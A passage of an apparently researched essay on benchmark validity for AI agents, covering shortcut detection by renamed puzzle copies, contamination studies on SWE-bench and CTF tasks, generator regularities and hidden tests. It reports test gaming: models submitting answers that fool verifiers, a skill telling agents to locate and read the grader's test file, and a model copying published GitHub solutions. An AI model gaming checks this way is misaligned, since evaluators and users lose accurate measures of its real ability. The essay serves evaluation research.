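Newer models still have this problem. Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, trained Qwen2.5-3B and the more recent Qwen3.5-4B to use tools. A trained agent's accuracy fell by nearly 25% when the interface changed in ways that were not in its training. The changes went beyond renaming and could place similar tools beside the right one, so the figure isn't directly comparable with PIPE's.

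Tajdini and colleagues also explain why ordinary training doesn't prevent this. An agent that reads descriptions and an agent that recognises names make the same calls on the training interface and earn the same reward. Training on several interfaces helps, but a model can still learn a separate habit for each. To address this, they show the model two versions of the same tool list and penalise it for choosing different tools. This recovered 10.5% of accuracy without harming performance on the original interface. Both models are small, so it would be good to see the experiment repeated on a model that companies would use as an agent.

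### Checking one answer twice

Helff and colleagues used their train puzzles to build a test that avoids the problem of unequal difficulty. The model reads descriptions of several trains, each labelled as going east or west, and must find a short rule that explains the labels. Suppose train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car. A shortcut is to answer that train0 goes east and train1 goes west.

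An ordinary verifier applies the answer to the trains and compares the directions, so it accepts both the rule about red cars and the list of trains. Isomorphic Perturbation Testing then applies the same answer to a copy of the puzzle in which train0 and train1 are renamed t1 and t2. The rule still works, but the list fails because it uses the old names. An answer that passes on the original and fails on the copy counts as a shortcut.

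The model answers only once and never sees the copy, so a difference between the two verdicts can't come from random variation between runs or from the copy being harder to solve. This is a big advantage over running the model again on a variant, but it requires an answer that can run on other data. The method could test an agent that submits a script for producing a list of products to reorder, but not one that submits only the list.

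Helff and colleagues tested 16 model configurations on 250 puzzles at each of four difficulty levels. The table lists the number of shortcuts for the six configurations in the GPT-5 and Olmo 3.1 families that best show the pattern. The last column adds the shortcuts to the real solutions, giving the score an ordinary verifier would report.

| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard puzzles really solved | Hard puzzles an ordinary verifier accepts |
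|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% | 8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% | 77% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2% | 5% |

Under the ordinary verifier, GPT-5-nano would rank well above GPT-5 on the hard puzzles, although GPT-5-nano really solved only 3% of them. Helff and colleagues count 40 shortcuts in the easier half of the benchmark and 458 in the harder half, but GPT-5-nano produced about three quarters of them, so the increase mostly reflects that one model.

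Giving GPT-5-mini more time to reason increased the number of shortcuts it took around the rules from 0 to 32 and then to 83 (the main text says 84). It also increased the share of hard puzzles that the model solved by finding the real rule, from 8% to 44%.

The other ten configurations produced no shortcuts. Helff and colleagues attribute shortcuts to reinforcement learning in which a program acts as the judge, but they had to presume how OpenAI's models were trained. Two Olmo 3 models known to have had such training produced no shortcuts, while Olmo 3.1, which had more of it, produced 13. Reinforcement learning may well be a cause, but these comparisons alone can't establish that.

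The training experiment is therefore more important. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, changing only the verifier. The ordinary verifier rewarded one copy, and a verifier that used the renamed puzzles rewarded the other. With the ordinary verifier, scores on the original and renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250, then separated, ending about 3.5 points apart out of a maximum of 10. With the other verifier, the gap stayed near zero.

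The researchers deliberately created an opportunity for the shortcut, and the test detected it when it appeared. This is strong evidence that the method works on this kind of puzzle. But these are logic problems with a single written answer, and they involve no files, tools or long sequence of decisions, so we can't infer from this result how often agents take shortcuts in ordinary work.

### Training on the test questions

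Contamination is easier to create on purpose, by training a model on the test. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran three contamination checks on 14 models and dropped the four that failed any of them. They then trained the other ten on five benchmarks and tried 20 ways of rewriting the questions. The ten models are small and now old.

Sun and colleagues contaminated models in two ways. For mild contamination, they mixed three copies of the benchmark with 20,000 unrelated examples and trained on the mixture once. For intensive contamination, they trained on the benchmark alone three times. Even mild contamination raised average scores by about 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 12 on GSM8K and by 26 on RepliQA, which asks about fictional people and places.

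They judged each rewriting by two measures:

- Fidelity is the share of questions on which the clean model gets the same verdict, right or wrong, before and after rewriting.
- Resistance is the share of rewritten questions on which the clean and contaminated models get the same verdict.

A good rewriting of a test must resist contamination and still measure what the original test measured. Replacing a mathematics test with a history test would give high resistance but would no longer measure mathematics. The table shows some results for mild contamination.

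| Rewriting | Fidelity, MMLU | Resistance, MMLU | Resistance, GSM8K | Resistance, RepliQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 88.2% | 74.8% | 70.9% |
| Typing errors | 92.7% | 88.3% | 74.3% | 75.7% |
| Synonyms | 93.5% | 88.8% | 74.8% | 77.3% |
| Translation into Chinese | 76.1% | 88.0% | 74.4% | 96.6% |
| Several changes combined (MPA) | 68.6% | 90.1% | 76.2% | 87.1% |
| New analytical questions on the same subject | 66.6% | 97.0% | – | – |

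Sixteen of the 20 methods try to preserve the meaning of the question. None of them gave significantly higher resistance than leaving the questions unedited on every benchmark where it applied. One should expect this from edits that don't change the correct answer.

The other four methods produce new questions with new answers. Sun and colleagues tried them on two benchmarks, MMLU and a school science test, and all four gave significantly higher resistance on both. But their fidelity was only 66% to 77%, and a language model supplied the answers, some of which were wrong.

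Rewriting that is meant to preserve a question's meaning can still change it. One original question asks at what age you can vote. The combined method turned it into a question about voting in the United States, which made the original answer wrong.

### Whether rewriting restored the clean score

A resistance of 75% does not establish that memorisation affected a quarter of the questions, because training on anything changes some answers. On the original GSM8K questions, the verdict changed on 25% of questions after mild contamination, while the average score rose by 12 points. About 18% of questions must therefore have gone from wrong to right and about 7% from right to wrong. Memorising the answers is unlikely to explain the changes from right to wrong. Testing a copy of each model trained only on the 20,000 unrelated examples would have shown how many answers change without contamination.

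Rewording alone also changes answers. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that paraphrasing makes some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong, and warns that this sensitivity can look like contamination. In Sun and colleagues' tests, substituting synonyms changed whether models' answers were marked correct on 6.5% of MMLU questions, although these models had passed every contamination check.

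Resistance, the share of questions on which a contaminated model and a clean one get the same verdict, limits how far apart their average scores can be. If they get the same verdict on 96.6% of questions, their averages differ by at most 3.4 points. Three of the RepliQA rewritings, all involving translation, must therefore have brought the contaminated models within five points of the clean ones on average. On MMLU, two of the four kinds of new question must have done the same. For the GSM8K rewritings, resistance was too low to tell whether the contaminated models' average returned to the clean level.

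The success on RepliQA is less impressive than it looks. The questions are about fictional people, and nobody can work out the answers without having read about them, so clean models answered few of the questions in any language. Translation stopped the contaminated models from recalling what they had memorised in English, so they failed too. On MMLU, where a model can know the answer for other reasons, translation made no difference to resistance.

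Even when a contaminated model's average score after rewriting matches a clean model's, its results on individual questions can differ. Suppose the clean model solves one question 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, while the contaminated model solves both 50% of the time after rewriting. Both models average 50%, but they differ by 40 percentage points on each question. In *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) recommend estimating the chance of solving each question from many answers, then averaging the absolute differences from the clean model. In this example, that gives an error of 40 points instead of zero.

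Hou and colleagues tested ways of changing how a contaminated model selects its words, rather than ways of rewriting the questions. They found that comparing averages had made earlier methods look substantially better than they were. Their measure would also suit rewritten questions, and collecting repeated answers to each question would remove some of the random changes that complicate Sun and colleagues' results.

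### When variants are contaminated too

A model can also gain an unfair advantage on a test without seeing its exact wording. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) reports that models that answer questions about images got inflated scores on a benchmark after training on paraphrases of its questions. Paraphrasing is therefore a poor way to keep a test secret or to detect a model that has seen it.

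Versions that also altered the images did detect the contamination. Clean models scored higher on these versions than on the originals, by 3 to 8 points in one set of tests. This property is helpful because a model's lower score on such a variant can't be explained by the variant being harder in general.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports the most troublesome result for task families. The models in its experiments trained on 10,000 examples, 5% of which were reworded questions from a reasoning benchmark called MuSR. They then answered both the questions they had seen reworded and other MuSR questions they had not seen in any form.

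| Model | Gain on seen questions | Gain on unseen questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points | 5.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2 points | 9.9 points | 3.3 points |

The gains are relative to the same model trained without the reworded questions. Comparing seen with unseen questions would show only the difference in the last column, which is one third of Olmo's gain and one quarter of Qwen's.

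Whether the rest counts as memorisation is debatable. The models improved on questions they had never seen, which is what people normally mean by learning. But they may have learned patterns specific to one benchmark, such as how its stories usually end, rather than a way of reasoning that would help elsewhere. Testing on new questions from the same source can't distinguish between these possibilities, because those questions share the same patterns. Measuring the full gain requires a version of the model that never saw the reworded questions, and outside researchers rarely have one.

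## Public tasks that models may have seen

Companies rarely publish their models' training data, so outsiders can usually only suspect that a model has seen a public task. They can change the task's surface and check whether the score drops, or they can ask the model for the answer directly. The two methods can give opposite results, even with the same models and tasks.

### Security puzzles with rewritten code

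Models may well have memorised the security puzzles that Honarvar and colleagues rewrote, because 14 of the 16 come from Intercode, a benchmark that draws on picoCTF, a public student competition. The researchers left the code unchanged or inserted one of five kinds of material, kept or replaced the original names, and scrambled the result or left it readable. This gives 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 versions of each puzzle. Across all models and repeated runs, agents made 1,040 attempts at each kind of version and nearly 25,000 in total. In each attempt, an agent could submit up to three flags and use up to 200,000 tokens.

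| Change to the code | Success with original names | Success with new names | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 97.3% | 0.7 points |
| Misleading comments | 97.0% | 96.1% | 0.9 |
| Redundant conditionals | 95.1% | 91.0% | 4.1 |
| Redundant functions | 94.3% | 89.4% | 4.9 |
| Redundant loops | 88.5% | 81.2% | 7.3 |
| All four combined | 64.0% | 55.7% | 8.3 |
| Scrambling (heavy obfuscation) | 28.4% | 27.1% | 1.3 |

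Renaming alone made a difference of about seven attempts in 1,040. It seems to have mattered more when the code also contained redundant conditionals, functions or loops. Many of the tool's new names come from the same kinds of source as those in the junk code, so an agent can no longer use names to tell the real program from the junk. Scores close to 100% also tend to move less, which probably exaggerates the contrast. Renaming before scrambling made almost no difference, as expected, because the scrambling program replaces all the names.

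The agents made 4,440 tool calls on the originals, 4,535 on the renamed versions and 8,776 on the versions that combined all the insertions. They used grep, a command that searches text, at most 26 times on the originals and 1,786 times on the versions with combined insertions. A competent programmer would also search a long, messy file this way, and the agents still solved most of these puzzles.

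The failures also suggest that agents had extra work to do. Of the failed attempts, 97.9% ended because the agent ran out of tokens, and only 1.1% because it had submitted three wrong flags. Wrong answers might have been more common if agents had been repeating remembered steps that no longer fitted. In one failed attempt at a scrambled puzzle, DeepSeek V3.2 quickly worked out what to do but made a syntax error in its script. It then tried several other approaches, and by the time it had a working script it had too few tokens left to finish.

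The 97.9% figure is less informative about the milder changes, because about 85% of all failures came from the scrambled versions. Running out of tokens also doesn't explain why an agent needed so many. An agent that usually recognises a puzzle and goes straight to the relevant line would also run out if it had to search. It would help to report the reasons for failure separately for each version and to repeat some runs with a larger token limit.

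There is better evidence that the agents weren't reciting flags. Each puzzle's flag stays the same in every version. Three of the puzzles only require running a program, and agents solved those however scrambled the code was. Assuming they solved those three every time, their success rate on the other 13 fell from about 97.5% on the originals to about 12% on the scrambled versions. Few of the original successes can therefore have come from a remembered flag, unless the agents could recall the flag only when they saw the original code.

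Extra work therefore best explains most of the fall, although the experiment had no comparison puzzles written after the models were trained. Asking four of the models to reason for longer made little difference, perhaps partly because longer reasoning leaves fewer tokens for tool use. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may well handle the clutter better.

### Remembering the flag

Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Reveree*, tested both recall and surface changes on the same set of puzzles, 27 from picoCTF and 61 from another benchmark, NYU-CTF. In each puzzle, the agent has to work out what a compiled program does without its source code.

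To test recall, they gave each model only the puzzle's description, with no program to examine and no tools, and asked for the flag. To test dependence on the surface, they renamed the puzzles or paraphrased their descriptions by hand, then reran each agent on the puzzles it had already solved. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5 and Codex, a version of GPT-5 specialised in programming.

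| | picoCTF | NYU-CTF |
|---|---|---|
| Complete flags recalled | 7.4% (Opus), none (GPT-5 and Codex) | None |
| Partial flags recalled | 18.5% to 25.9% | At most 3.3% |
| Puzzles solved normally | 81% to 93% | 28% to 48% |
| Fall after renaming | 4 to 5 points | 7.7 to 30 points |
| Fall after paraphrasing | 0 to 5 points | 7.7 to 25 points |

The models remembered more about picoCTF than about NYU-CTF, yet their scores fell less on picoCTF. Contrary to what the recall test suggests, someone who saw only the score drops might have concluded that the agents had memorised NYU-CTF and understood picoCTF.

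This is less strange than it looks, because neither edit changes the flag, so a model that remembers it can still pass.

The larger drops on NYU-CTF are poor evidence of memorisation, because Benkraouda and colleagues selected puzzles that each agent had solved in a single attempt. Selecting on one success creates a false gap, especially on NYU-CTF, where agents solve fewer than half the puzzles.

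They also ran each of four models with four sets of prompting instructions, which helps to estimate the size of this effect. Of the puzzles that a model solved with at least one set, it solved 72% with all four and 10% with only one. A puzzle solved with one set of instructions therefore had roughly a 9% chance of going unsolved with another. That average covers both benchmarks, so the figure for NYU-CTF is probably higher.

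Opus's 7.7-point fall on NYU-CTF therefore needs no further explanation. GPT-5's 30-point fall might, but judging by the percentages, it amounts to only about six puzzles out of 20.

The recall test has limits too. It counts four consecutive characters of a flag as a partial match, and a model might guess those if the flag spells out a phrase related to the puzzle. A model is much less likely to guess a complete flag. Opus gave two of the 27 complete flags from picoCTF, and it solved about 25 of those puzzles when it had the program. So Opus recalled some flags but probably solved most of the puzzles by analysing them, although seeing the program might have helped it remember more.

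### Renaming a software project

Most of the concern about memorised agent tasks has centred on software repair. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks based on real problems in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the original problem report and the project's code from before the repair. It passes if its changes satisfy tests it can't see. The reports and the repairs are public.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, changed these tasks in four ways (this is not the Chen who proposed metamorphic testing):

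- A language model rewords the problem report, and a second model and an engineer check that nothing essential is missing.
- A program replaces the project's own names for files, functions and classes.
- Functions in the files that need repair appear in a different order.
- The code near the fault does the same thing in a different way.

The new names are consistent, so if "Query" becomes "Ledger" and "Set" becomes "Suite", then "QuerySet" becomes "LedgerSuite" everywhere. The agent works only with the new names, and a translator converts its commands back. For the last two changes, the researchers kept a version only if the fault remained and the tests that had passed before still passed.

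| Change | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Reworded report | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% |
| New names | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% |
| Reordered functions | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% |
| Rewritten code | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% |
| All four | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% |
| Average actions per task, unchanged → all four | 20 → 33 | 11 → 20 | 46 → 100 |

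Rewording the report made almost no difference, so these agents don't seem to depend on its exact phrasing. But the reworded reports still contain everything the agent needs. People often ask a coding agent for a repair in one or two vague sentences, and we can't tell from this result how agents would handle those requests. They also leave out information, so using them would change more than the surface of the task.

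New names had the largest effect of the four changes, at 6 to 7.4 points, compared with 0.7 points in the security puzzles. This is probably because the puzzles are short programs, while in a large project an agent uses names to find the right file among many. Chen and colleagues broke down the extra actions by type for two models, and more than 80% went into exploring the project. In one task from Django, a popular tool for building websites, the agent took 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones, and submitted the same repair both times.

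Informative names also help people who have never seen a project. A newcomer can guess from "QuerySet" that the code deals with database queries, whereas "LedgerSuite" suggests accounting. The new names might therefore have made the tasks harder for anyone.

To check this, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after the model's release. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the changes. They concluded that the changes don't make tasks harder.

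That conclusion is a bit too strong for 19 successes. On the older tasks, the changes reduced GPT-5.4-mini's success by about a quarter. The same proportional loss on the newer tasks would have been only four or five successes, which chance could easily hide. The rise in effort is more convincing. The changes increased the number of actions by 76% on the older tasks but only 8% on the newer ones, and input tokens by 255% and 22% respectively. If the new names were simply confusing, one would expect the agent to need much more effort on both sets. However, the two sets come from different projects, so a better control would use new problems from the same projects.

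Chen and colleagues also tested recall directly. They gave each model a task's identifier and a little of the problem report, then revealed more of the report over several rounds. Human experts judged whether the model produced details it hadn't been given. Every model showed signs of recall on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% it recalled details of the actual repair or its tests.

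These shares are larger than the falls of 6 to 11 points in the table. A model may know which file a repair changed and still be unable to repair the fault, or it may not need that knowledge to repair it. Comparing falls on tasks the model recalled well with falls on tasks it didn't recall could help investigate this. The researchers tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall, and its score fell by 14.4 points, more than any other model's. But they don't report its fall on the remaining 200 tasks, so the larger fall could be specific to that model.

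### Looking for memory without changing the task

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for abandoning the benchmark, and neither comes from testing altered tasks.

The first is that many of the tests are faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests require details of the original repair that aren't in the problem report, and others check for unrelated improvements. The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so an agent that failed them all could score at most about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

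The other reason is contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. Each model reproduced the original repair or exact details of the problem report for some tasks. GPT-5 had seen the repairs and could have revealed them, but another model checked the strongest cases for such leaks. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks each model remembered, so the results show that contamination exists but not how much it raised scores.

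The two problems make each other worse. If a hidden test requires a parameter with a particular name, an agent that has memorised the repair has a large advantage over one that only understands the problem. In one such task, GPT-5.2's reasoning included a remark that the parameter might have appeared around a certain version of Django. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks (6% of the benchmark) that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

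A model that knows where to make a repair may also be relying on memory. *Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) cites an experiment by Liang and colleagues in which models had to name the relevant files without seeing the project. They were right up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench tasks and up to 53% on tasks from other projects. The 53% shows that models can often guess a file's location from the problem report. Only the difference between the two figures suggests memory, and some of that could come from SWE-bench's projects having more predictable names.

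Song also had Claude Opus 4.6 solve nine SWE-bench tasks five times each in separate sessions. On two tasks, all five repairs were identical and matched or nearly matched the published ones. They fitted the project's code exactly although the model hadn't been shown it, which is hard to explain without memory. A third task had looked suspicious because Opus 4.5 had recalled a comment from the code, but Opus 4.6 wrote varied repairs for it. The experiment is very small, but it's a good reason to check tasks individually instead of assuming a whole benchmark is memorised.

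### Removing the tasks a model has probably seen

If contamination raises scores, agents should do worse on tasks that their models haven't seen. Wu, He and colleagues (2026) tried to identify those tasks in *BenchChecker*. They tested whether a model could complete rare pieces of a project's code, a sign that it had trained on the project, and whether the repair was still in the project's public code when the model's training data ended. They counted a task as contaminated if both tests were positive.

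They validated the method on three open models whose training data they could inspect. On SWE-bench Verified, it found about 98% of the contaminated tasks and wrongly flagged at most 10% of the others. The method is good at detecting whether a model was exposed to a repair, but it doesn't show whether the model remembers that repair.

For most of the leading agents, 174 of the 500 tasks remained. These are the results for the agent with the highest score, TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed:

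| Estimated time for a person to make the repair | All tasks | Solved | Tasks left after exclusion | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 87% | 57 | 84% |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 261 | 79% | 91 | 80% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 45% | 25 | 36% |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 33% | 1 | 0% |
| All | 500 | 78.8% | 174 | 74.7% |

The overall score fell by 4.1 points, but the remaining tasks include a larger share of long ones. If the agent's success rate at each level of difficulty had stayed the same, its score would still have fallen to 76.3%. The change in difficulty therefore accounts for about 2.5 of the 4.1 points. By the same calculation, it accounts for about half of the 6.7-point fall for the second-placed agent, which used Claude 4 Sonnet.

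Wu and colleagues emphasise the tasks that take one to four hours, where each of the ten best agents lost at least 20% of its original success rate. In that group, TRAE solved 10 of the 17 excluded tasks (59%) and 9 of the 25 that remained (36%). With so few tasks, the margin of error on the difference is about 30 percentage points. The other nine agents show the same pattern, but they add little evidence because they attempted the same tasks and most used closely related models.

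The remaining tasks may also be unusual. Nearly all of the repairs are older than the models' training data, so a task usually remains because someone later removed or rewrote its repair. Developers may be more likely to do that when the original problem was complicated. Testing a model trained before any of the repairs on both the excluded and remaining tasks would show whether the two groups were equally difficult to begin with.

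Across models, the relative loss shrank from 42.5% in 2023 to 5.2% in 2025. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that newer models generalise better, which seems plausible because a stronger model has less need to remember a repair. Having seen a repair doesn't guarantee success. All ten leading agents failed 30 tasks with repairs that their models had probably seen, and they failed 16 of these mainly because they looked for the fault in the wrong place.

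### Newer models and replacement benchmarks

Newer models may depend less on memory and still remember more. *E2E-SWE* (2026) asks agents to build a whole program from a specification based on a public project. To detect copying, it breaks the agent's code into overlapping sequences of 12 tokens, and calculates the share that also appears in the original:

containment = |*G*<sub>12</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>12</sub>| / |*G*<sub>12</sub>|

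*G*<sub>12</sub> is the set of sequences in the agent's code and *R*<sub>12</sub> the set in the original. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each exceeded 50% overlap on 24 to 30 tasks, and 75% on 8 to 13. Eight other models never exceeded 50% on any task. Every model worked from the same specifications, so the specifications alone can't explain the overlap. The three Claude models probably remembered a good deal of the original code, though that doesn't mean they would have failed without it.

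When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer software repairs in which OpenAI's tests had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, fixed or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks, and Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 that remain.

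The researchers also found leakage that doesn't involve training data. With internet access, one leading model copied published solutions from GitHub in 351 of the tasks it solved. When the researchers blocked GitHub, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks. If a model has internet access, a surface gap may therefore reflect looking up the answer rather than memory, because new names would make the published solution harder to find.

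The repaired tasks would suit a renaming experiment. When an agent solves 99% of the originals, a clear drop in its score after renaming would be much easier to interpret than the results from GPT-5.4-mini, which failed most of the newer tasks to begin with.

Writing new tasks avoids the problem of published repairs. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) had engineers write 284 new tasks about 18 public projects for *SWE Atlas*. The tasks involve answering questions about the code, writing tests or reorganising code. For two of these three types, they compared agents' work with the reference solutions and found no clear evidence that solutions had leaked. The agents may still know the projects, including their file names and layout. New names made the biggest difference in Chen and colleagues' experiment, so a renamed version of these tasks could show how much that familiarity helps when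 there is no published solution to remember.

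## Shortcuts that all the variants share

Renamed files and newly written tasks can expose an agent that remembers old tasks, but not one that relies on something every task in the family has in common. A shortcut that depends only on what stays constant works on the original and on every variant, so the surface gap is zero, just as it would be for an agent that had learned the procedure.

| What stays constant | A shortcut that works on every variant | A change that would expose it |
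|---|---|---|
| A verifier the agent can read | Copy the expected values from the test file | Keep the tests out of reach |
| The output layout | Write saved formulas into saved cell addresses | Move the block of cells |
| The file structure | Always add up the third column | Reorder the columns |
| A habit of the task generator | Use a telltale pattern in the data | Use tasks from another author |

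### A skill that tells agents to read the tests

Zhao and colleagues print in full a skill from SkillFlow's hospital-bed task whose first step is to find and read the verifier's test file. The skill tells the agent to learn from this file which cells the verifier checks, how much error it tolerates, and whether it checks formulas or their results. It includes a few lines of code that search for any file with "test" in its name, and later repeats the advice: "Never skip reading the test file." The skill also contains a good deal of real spreadsheet procedure, including how to look up a figure by two keys, calculate a weighted mean and preserve the formatting.

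This instruction is as reusable as the formulas, since it would help with any task whose tests the agent could read. An agent that learned it on hospital tasks and used it on port tasks would have transferred something, but part of what it transferred would be knowledge of how the tasks are graded. That knowledge wouldn't help someone using the agent at work, where there is no test file to find.

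Zhao and colleagues print an attempt in which the agent followed an earlier version of the instruction and found no test file for the task. This attempt is therefore not evidence that SkillFlow's gains come from reading tests. The printed version of the skill seems to have been written after the attempt, because it warns against a mistake the agent made there. If so, the advice to read the test file stayed in the skill even after the agent had found no such file.

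The skill's main lesson is harder to classify. It tells agents to store each formula's result in the workbook, since their software library doesn't calculate it. Excel normally calculates the results when someone opens the file, so a person might never notice they were missing. The lesson is useful to a company whose other software reads workbooks without calculating the formulas, but otherwise it mostly helps agents pass the test.

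Following it also put the real work at risk. The agent's first attempt to insert the results replaced some of the formulas with plain numbers, and it had to start again from the original workbook. It then ran a script saved with the skill, which reported that all 167 formula cells had stored results. The script checks only that a result is present, so it would have accepted wrong numbers.

The variants also share a layout. In the hospital task, the weighted mean goes in row 50, with the percentages in cells H35 to H40 and the weights in H26 to H31. An agent working on a sibling task about web service reliability wrote the same formula with the same addresses. In a third task, about ports, the percentages also start at H35. The skill's sample lookup formula fixes the source data to rows 21 to 38, as in the hospital task. The skill also tells agents to examine the layout first, so they need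 not copy the addresses blindly. Moving each block down by three rows would show whether they copy them anyway.

Researchers could also delete the lines about grading from a skill and test it again. If the score stays the same, those lines weren't responsible for the gain. At SkillFlow's reported costs for Opus 4.6, ten runs of each version on an eight-task family would cost about $100.

### Learning the generator

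Training an agent on thousands of generated variants makes memorising each answer impractical. But the training rewards any rule that works on all the variants, including rules that depend on how the generating program builds them.

Suppose a program generates tasks about matching invoices to payments. It draws the invoice amounts in whole euros and copies them to make the payments. It then picks five payments and adds an error of 50.01 to 200 euros to each. The correct payments are all in whole euros, while nearly all the wrong ones have cents. An agent can therefore find nearly all the errors by listing the payments with cents, without looking at any invoices.

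If each error has a one in a hundred chance of ending in zero cents, this trick finds all five with probability

0.99<sup>5</sup> ≈ 95%

A new random seed changes the suppliers, the amounts and which payments are wrong, but the trick still solves 95% of the tasks. Comparing scores on published and secret seeds would therefore show no gap, and running 10,000 more seeds would only give a more precise estimate of that 95%. On a real company's payments, the agent would flag almost everything, because real payments usually have cents.

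Gu and colleagues' experiment with renamed tools suggests that shortcuts shared by all the variants are a practical problem. The tool names were constant across the training tasks, and on household tasks the agents' gains disappeared when symbols replaced the names. New tasks with the original names would have shown only the gains. The experiment changed the interface, however. Testing trained agents on tasks from a second, independently written generator would show more directly whether they had learned patterns specific to the first.

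### When learning the family is learning the procedure

An agent that solves every task a family can produce has sometimes learned what the family was meant to teach. If the invoice program drew amounts with cents, the trick would fail and the agent would have to compare the two lists. With enough variety, the real procedure may be the simplest rule that still works. Regularities can also be worth learning. If a supplier always puts the total in the last row, it is sensible for an employee to look there first.

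Relying on a regularity is a problem if it won't hold where people use the agent. A supplier's layout may stay the same for years, but there is no reason to expect a pattern produced by the task generator to appear in anyone's accounts. Scores from within the family can't distinguish these two kinds of regularity, because both raise the scores equally.

If the designer knows which shortcut the agent might be using, a few tasks can test whether it uses that shortcut or follows the procedure. In one set, every payment has cents, so cents don't help identify the wrong ones. In another, the wrong payments are in whole euros and only some of the correct ones have cents. An agent that lists exactly the payments with cents has almost certainly used the shortcut. This is better evidence than an ordinary drop in score, because an agent that found the task harder would make different mistakes.

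Usually the designer doesn't know the regularity, or would have removed it. A second author can then write tasks for the same procedure without seeing the first author's tasks or program. Here is an invented result for an agent trained only on the first author's tasks:

| | First author's tasks | Second author's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 42% |
| After training | 90% | 52% |
| Gain | 50 points | 10 points |

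Only a fifth of the gain carried over. The scores before training show that the second author's tasks weren't simply harder, but those tasks might still require a step that the first author's never did. To check, the designer can write the procedure down as a skill, using only the first author's tasks, and give it to an untrained agent. If that agent does well on both sets, the same procedure works for both, and the trained agent probably learned something narrower. Training another agent on the second author's tasks and testing it on the first's would show whether transfer is also poor in the other direction.

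### Keeping the tests private

Hiding the tests is the easiest protection, and there is little reason to leave it out. Zhu and colleagues keep their tests outside the workspace and apply them only after the agent has submitted its work. Moving the files takes almost no effort. Writing fair tests takes much more, because the agent can't see them and the instruction has to state every requirement. For some of Zhu and colleagues' tasks, a second expert has as many as 34 checks to review.

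Private tests can still leak through feedback. The model that writes SkillFlow's skills receives a list of failed tests and is instructed to trust test results over the agent's own account. In one failure that Zhao and colleagues print, the verifier reported that cell H12 was empty when it should have contained 612.5. A model that sees such a message can infer that the verifier reads stored results, even without seeing the test file. SkillTransferBench also gives the learner verifier feedback on the anchor task after each practice round.

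This feedback can reveal conventions that the held-out tasks' verifiers share, though not the answers to those tasks. Zhu and colleagues prevented unfair failures by removing inconsistencies from their tasks, but this may also have made the conventions more uniform and easier to learn.

Designers could reduce the leak by reporting only whether the agent passed, but then the agent would learn less about its real mistakes. A better compromise is to give detailed feedback during practice and grade the final test in a different style. Agents should also have some tests they can run, since programmers normally do. Lei and colleagues use public tests for the basic requirements and hidden ones for unusual cases.

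### Tasks with traps

Lei and colleagues' adversarial tasks offer agents an easy solution that can pass a shallow check.

| Family | The tempting solution | Why it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Patch the tax calculation for individual states | The underlying fault remains |
| Missing data | Replace missing temperatures with zero | The average is too low |
| Repeating failed requests | Keep retrying when the login has expired | The agent needs a new login |
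| Downloading numbered pages | Trust the first page count the service gives | The download may be incomplete |

If three temperature readings are 20, 22 and 24 degrees and a fourth is missing, the average of the known readings is 22. The trap is to replace the missing reading with zero, which gives an average of 16.5.

The expired-login trap is especially useful because it tests whether an agent knows when the family's procedure applies. Waiting and retrying is the right response to a failed request on the earlier tasks, but not when the login has expired. An agent that has learned only "if a request fails, retry" can therefore do well on the earlier tasks and fail this one. Another variant with different names and waiting times would not reveal that failure.

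The table below adds up the published results of ten models on the 30 adversarial tasks. The figure for raw records comes from the average that Lei and colleagues report.

| What the agent could use | Solved, out of 300 attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No skills | 131 | 43.7% |
| Its own skills, written before any task | 113 | 37.7% |
| Its own skills, revised after failures | 115 | 38.3% |
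| Its own skills, revised after every task | 123 | 41.0% |
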